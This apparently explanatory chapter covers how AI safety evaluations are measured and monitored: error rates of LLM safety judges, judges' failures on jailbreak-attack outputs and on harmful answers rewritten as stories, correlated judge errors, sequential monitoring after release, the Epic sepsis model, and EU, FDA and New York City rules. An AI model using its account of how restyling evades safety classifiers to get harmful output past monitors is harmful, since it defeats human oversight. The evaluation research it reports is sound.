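Specificity matters most when harm is rare. If 14 in 100,000 answers are harmful, a judge with a specificity of 99% wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers, so it will flag about 1,000 harmless answers along with 13 harmful ones. Williams and colleagues tested their forecasts of ChatGPT's behaviour by comparing the rates a judge measured before release with the rates a judge measured afterwards, so agreement between them does not show that either rate was right.

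### When the judge's errors depend on the system

The correction still works if harm becomes more or less common, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence. But it fails if the judge's error rates change from one system to the next.

The grader made mistakes in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of language-model assistants that keep a memory of earlier tasks. The researchers compared the grader's labels with a person's for 855 pairs of answers, one written without the memory and one with it.

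| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's specificity | 95% | 83% |
| Answers the judge flagged | 13% | 34% |
| Answers the person labelled unsafe | 10% | 21% |

Memory made the assistants less safe, raising the rate of unsafe responses by 11 percentage points, but the judge's labels showed a rise of 20 points. Applying the correction with the error rates measured without memory would have lowered the 34% only to 32%.

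Comparisons between models can have larger errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, was only 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.38 for the other. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. This judge marked answers right or wrong, but the same algebra applies to a judge that labels responses as harmful or safe.

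### Judging answers produced under attack

Developers often validate a judge on ordinary answers and then use it to count how often attacks get past a model's safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests whether judges remain accurate in that setting. Its researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and put them to four models using five attack methods. People then rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. By that standard 1,437 answers, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper also gives the total as 6,442 and swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts support the figures here.)

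For their main comparison, the researchers balanced the data so that half of the answers from every pairing of model and attack were harmful. Guessing would therefore be right half the time, and four existing judges did little better. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject, and these effects interacted. One judge correctly labelled 45% of a Llama model's answers to plain requests, but 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Moving the cut-off for a harmful label would not solve the problem, because AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off, also varied. Another judge's AUROC on the Llama model's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally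 poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit violence.

The "coin flip" result applies only to answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. Like the skin lesions that doctors select for biopsy, these answers are not typical. They exclude most of the obvious refusals, which judges rarely get wrong, so accuracy on a whole test would not necessarily be near chance. The study also provides little evidence about missed harm, since nobody read the answers that the fifth judge had passed.

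False alarms by the grader can greatly inflate an attack's reported success. Testers usually count an attack on a request as successful if the grader flags any of the model's answers. If a model gives 100 harmless answers and the grader has a specificity of 0.95, meaning it wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%, assuming independent errors. An attack can therefore look more successful just because it produces more answers.

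The researchers adjusted for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the adjustment. This adjustment doesn't account for harmful answers the judge missed. Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are, so it isn't safe to use the precision measured for one attack to correct the results of another. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

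### Changes of style and of instructions

A judge can also miss harm because of the way an answer is written. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news reports and as stories. People who labelled the rewritten answers agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the harm had survived the rewriting. The judges were less consistent, especially on stories:

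| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original style | Harmful answers missed, as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% |

The test had only 50 harmful answers, so WildGuard's increase amounts to five answers, but the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more when the answers were written as stories. It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless answers in that style (14%, down from 22%). If a fifth of a model's answers were harmful, the classifier would flag 35% of all its answers in the original style and 24% as stories. A developer could mistake this drop, which comes only from the change of style, for an improvement in safety.

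A newer judge did better across languages. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's labels with a person's on 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Their agreement on which answers were harmful had a *kappa* of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge was about equally reliable in each form.

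The same judge's results nevertheless depend heavily on its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. They varied in whether the judge assessed an answer claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether it was given the role of a safety expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 12 sets to judge six models' answers to HarmBench's 400 requests, producing about 28,800 judgments.

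For DeepSeek V3, the harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the grader's instructions, although the answers being graded were identical. Rewording the instructions while keeping the same structure and role could move the rate by 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model every time, but the order of some closely matched models changed with the instructions.

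Most of the disagreement concerned copyright, which a quarter of the requests were about. The harmful rate for those requests varied by 39.6 points across the instructions, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other subject. People may also disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so a more precise definition might help more than a better judge. The study has no human labels, so we can't tell from it which wording of the instructions is right. Running several wordings and reporting the range takes little effort, but the true rate may lie outside that range.

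### Harm that several judges miss

Judges differ widely in which kind of error they make. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 answers. HarmBench's classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of its flags was a false alarm. Three small general-purpose models raised few false alarms but missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful answers. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), which tested 20 judges on conversations with AI companions, the judges wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 26%.

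To save money, testers can have a cheap judge label every answer and send only those it is unsure about to a stronger judge. This fails when the cheap judge is confident and wrong. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm. Of 267 answers that people labelled harmful, Jev confidently rated 30 as safe, so the stronger judge would never have seen them. Two other safety classifiers each confidently missed about half of the same 30, but would have missed only about three each if their errors were independent of Jev's.

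In a separate audit, people labelled as harmful ten answers that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten. This may not mean that the two stronger models miss obvious harm, because the audit's two human labellers agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.21) and did not both label any of the ten as harmful. Some of the apparent judge error is therefore disagreement about what counts as harm, and testers need to settle that in a written definition before they can measure a judge.

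### What better labels cost

The most dependable remedy is to have people label answers from the system and setting that the claim concerns. Results from other systems or settings are a poor substitute. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that a judge's performance on one safety dataset did not predict its performance on two others, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge in Korean but seventh in Japanese.

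Human labels are expensive, and the correction formula does not always make good use of them. Suppose the true harmful rate is 5.9%, as in the first example, the judge has labelled a very large number of answers, and the testers can afford 200 human labels. They could use those labels in three ways:

| Use of the 200 human labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Measure the judge's error rates on 100 harmless and 100 harmful answers, then correct its count | 4.7 points |
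| Ignore the judge and count the harmful answers in a random sample | 3.3 points |
| Combine the random sample with the judge's labels | 2.4 points |

The correction does worst here, leaving a range of about 1% to 11% for the true rate. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity, so labelling more harmless answers would narrow the range faster than labelling more harmful ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared the first two options on a public dataset of people's preferences between chatbots, and none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough for the correction to be the better option.

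The third option starts from the harmful rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by

λ × (judge's rate on all the answers − judge's rate on the sample)

where λ is a weight that minimises the expected error. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate falls back on the human labels. In Fiedler's tests this method was the most consistent, though it still put the 4.8-point difference in biology at about 14 points. It also needs new human labels for every system tested. The correction formula can reuse old ones, but only if the judge's error rates have stayed the same, and the testers need some new labels to check that.

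Adding judges is cheaper but achieves less than the number of votes suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges they are worth is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The three averaged 71% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, whereas the majority vote of three independent judges with 71% accuracy would have been right about 80% of the time. Adding eight other judges raised the majority vote's accuracy only to 71%.

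*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same in tests that were mostly about whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent judges, and the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. On one dataset, even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Testers can still use disagreement between judges to choose which answers a person should read, but the answers that judges agree on may also be wrong.

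Testers can also drop the requests whose answers are hardest to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a subset of 41 of its original 100 requests, on which the judges' average accuracy was 70%. Part of the gain over the full set may be luck, because the researchers chose the 41 by the judges' accuracy on the same labels. A low rate of harmful answers on those 41 requests is also no evidence about the other 59, which may include the subtle kinds of harm that judges are most likely to miss.

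## How is a claim checked after release, and what does the law require?

Stress tests and accurate graders support a claim about a system at release. *Monitoring* repeats the original test while people use the system. Suppose the hospital replaces its pneumonia classifier with a better one, which the developer says misses 10% of sick patients in every group. To monitor that claim, the hospital would keep measuring the miss rates, using the same definitions and groups, and raise an alarm once the claim had probably become false.

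### Alarms with and without outcomes

Some alarms use only a system's inputs and outputs, such as patients' ages, the brightness of their X-rays or the share of patients referred. Software can calculate these figures the same day, but they cannot show whether a change is harmful. The fall in group B's referral rate after the vaccination campaign would set off such an alarm, even though the classifier still caught the same share of sick patients. Under concept shift, errors can multiply without setting off an alarm, because the inputs can look the same as before.

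*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examines the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose 43%, although the hospitals had a third fewer patients. The model might have been failing on a new disease, or many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and their remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. This may have been sensible even if the alerts were accurate, since too many alerts can overwhelm staff.

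Alarms based on outcomes measure harm directly, but they come later. A court must wait two years to learn whether a defendant reoffends within two years. Outcomes can also be missing for the people a system fails, as when the hospital diagnoses only the patients the classifier refers. With a prevalence of 30%, a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 10%, 30 of every 660 patients who are not referred have pneumonia. Staff would need to examine about 22 of those patients to find one missed case.

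### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose the classifier's performance has not changed, and the hospital tests it every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If each test uses only that month's patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If each test uses all the data since release, the risk grows more slowly because the tests share data. It reaches about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and keeps growing as long as testing continues.

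The hospital could use a version of the Bonferroni correction, giving half of the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm to the first test, a quarter to the second and so on. The tenth test could then raise a false alarm only about once in 20,000 times, but it would also miss most real problems.

A *sequential test* instead limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however often anyone looks. One kind works like a series of bets. The hospital starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each sick patient:

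- If the classifier missed the patient, multiply the score by 0.13/0.10, or 1.3.
- If it caught the patient, multiply the score by 0.87/0.90, or about 0.967.

If the true miss rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.9 × 0.967 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By a theorem of probability, such a score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so setting the alarm at 20 limits the lifetime risk of a false alarm to 5%. The score reaches 20 after an average of 650 to 700 sick patients if the true miss rate is 13%, and after about 120 if it is 20%.

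Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, extend this idea to any error measure with a fixed range, and to cases where the error rate before release is itself uncertain. Their method raises an alarm when

lower bound on error since release > upper bound on error before release + tolerance

where the tolerance is the largest increase that users are willing to accept. In one simulation, with 1,000 labelled cases from before release, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on the new error rate had to be about 7.5 points above the old measurement before the alarm sounded. A small test before release therefore makes later monitoring less sensitive.

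The method is designed not to raise an alarm for harmless shifts. When Podkopaev and Ramdas fed altered images to a network trained on clean handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the frame consistently triggered the alarm, although to a person that is arguably the mildest change tested.

When data drift over time, the method tracks the average error since release, which can hide a late rise in errors. If the hospital's miss rate stayed at 10% for two years and then jumped to 20%, the average would take more than ten months to pass 13%. Starting a new test at every step avoids this delay, but the guarantee then covers only the average time until a false alarm, not the chance of ever having one.

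Newer methods try to use fewer true outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to predict the missing outcomes and a few true ones to correct for its errors. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the predictions are, as long as some true outcomes arrive in every round, but bad predictions can delay a real alarm. In tests on images, language models and telecommunications, the method gave earlier warnings than existing methods. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses no true outcomes after release. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods rely on assumptions about the monitored model that are difficult to check.

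*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) proposes monitoring several cut-offs at once and marking those that have become too risky. After an alarm, a hospital could then switch to a safer cut-off instead of withdrawing the system.

### The cost for small groups

No statistical method can make up for a lack of cases. To compare miss rates p₁ and p₂ in two groups, the number of sick patients needed in each group is about

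7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives a single test an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose a small hospital X-rays 2,000 patients a year, 30% of whom have pneumonia. If group B makes up a tenth of them, the hospital sees 60 sick patients from group B each year.

| Miss rates to tell apart | Sick patients needed per group | Years to collect them from group B |
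|---|---|---|
| 10% and 13% | 1,770 | 30 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 11 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 3 |
| 10% and 30% | 60 | 1 |

If the hospital used all of its sick patients from the larger group, it would need about 1,070 from group B to tell 13% from 10%, which would still take 18 years. Tolerating a 20% chance of a false alarm instead of 5% would reduce the original 1,770 only to about 1,020. The hospital will probably have replaced the classifier long before it sees that many, so the absence of an alarm is little evidence of how well the classifier works for group B.

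Hospitals can pool their data to reach these numbers sooner. But a pooled result is an average across hospitals, and a classifier that works well for group B at nine of them may work badly for that group at the tenth.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospitalisations, found an AUROC of 0.63. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, the model had raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the alerts were correct.

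Much of the gap seems to come from how sepsis was labeled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of infection.

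In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that it can adjust to each hospital's past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The table compares its results with those for the first version in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

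| AUROC | Epic's figures | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.54 to 0.72 at 11 sites |
| Second version | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 in four health systems |

The second version is clearly better, since it beat the first in all four systems. But the improvement is smaller than it looks in the table, because the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 when Wong and colleagues tested it on the same patients as the second. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

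Despite the model's good AUROC, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at a cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases. That cut-off was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. At Michigan these patients were 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases.

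The result also depends on the unit of analysis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. A hospital that monitors the model has to use the same unit as the original claim, or it may mistake a change of method for a change in performance.

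Using the model can distort the outcomes used to check it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture. Wong and colleagues used those orders to identify suspected infections, so the orders could help a false alarm count as correct. They consider a large effect unlikely, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived and all four systems had already used the old one. Early treatment could also make a correct alert look wrong by preventing the predicted sepsis.

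The study's fairness audit found no major differences in performance beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. This evidence is weak for some groups. The four systems together had 4,782 sepsis cases among White patients and 1,824 among Black patients, but only 526 among Hispanic and 198 among Asian patients. The researchers also analysed each system separately. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had 30 cases among Asian patients in about a year, and at that rate it would take about 60 years to reach 1,770.

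### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also examine the data for bias and ensure that they suit the place and setting in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, including resilience to errors and protection against poisoned data and adversarial inputs. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data after release to check that the system still complies.

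Together, these articles require more than a single measurement, but they do not specify which shifts a provider must test, which fairness measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. Technical standards could settle some of this. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the others.

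Partly because of this delay, the EU has postponed the rules through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 10 and 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 72 is in a later chapter, but it probably has little practical effect yet, because the requirements whose compliance providers would monitor do not yet apply. For the same reason, nobody can yet say how well providers comply.

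The amendment also addresses the problem of unknown group membership. It widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Planned changes to medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. If a manufacturer later retrains a device's model, the model may no longer match the version the FDA reviewed. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and validate them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

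The plan covers changes to the device, but distribution shift can make a claim false even when the device stays the same. A manufacturer could use a plan to prepare for shift, for example by proposing to retrain a model on each new hospital's records. The plan's value would then depend on how the retrained models are validated, since models that score alike on ordinary tests can perform differently in stress tests.

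The guidance does not require a test under distribution shift. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable duties. Manufacturers choose whether to submit a plan, so there is no compliance rate in the usual sense.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and requires the employer to publish a summary of the results. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate. This *impact ratio* measures demographic parity, so it doesn't account for who was qualified.

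The law requires one measurement a year, on past or test data. It doesn't require testing under distribution shift or set a passing score. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit may also combine data on several employers' applicants, who could differ as a group from the applicants of the employer relying on the audit.

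An example in the city's rules shows how easily a result can change. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving an impact ratio of 0.79, the only one in the example below the four-fifths threshold. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor could also have left this group out, because the rules allow auditors to exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

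The same example omits 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, but it would fall below 0.8 if 22 of those 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found that many audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule once missing demographic data is taken into account.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and found 116 published between July 2023 and November 2024. These covered only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. For instance, a tool is covered if its output counts for more than any other criterion, but not if the employer gives another criterion equal weight. The published audits may also overrepresent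 good results, since an employer with bad results can stop using the tool. Yearly audits could serve as a simple form of monitoring, but some employers and auditors replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard for outsiders to see what changed.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, and staff correctly directed only three of the investigators' 12 test calls to its complaints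 line. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more reviews on its own initiative.
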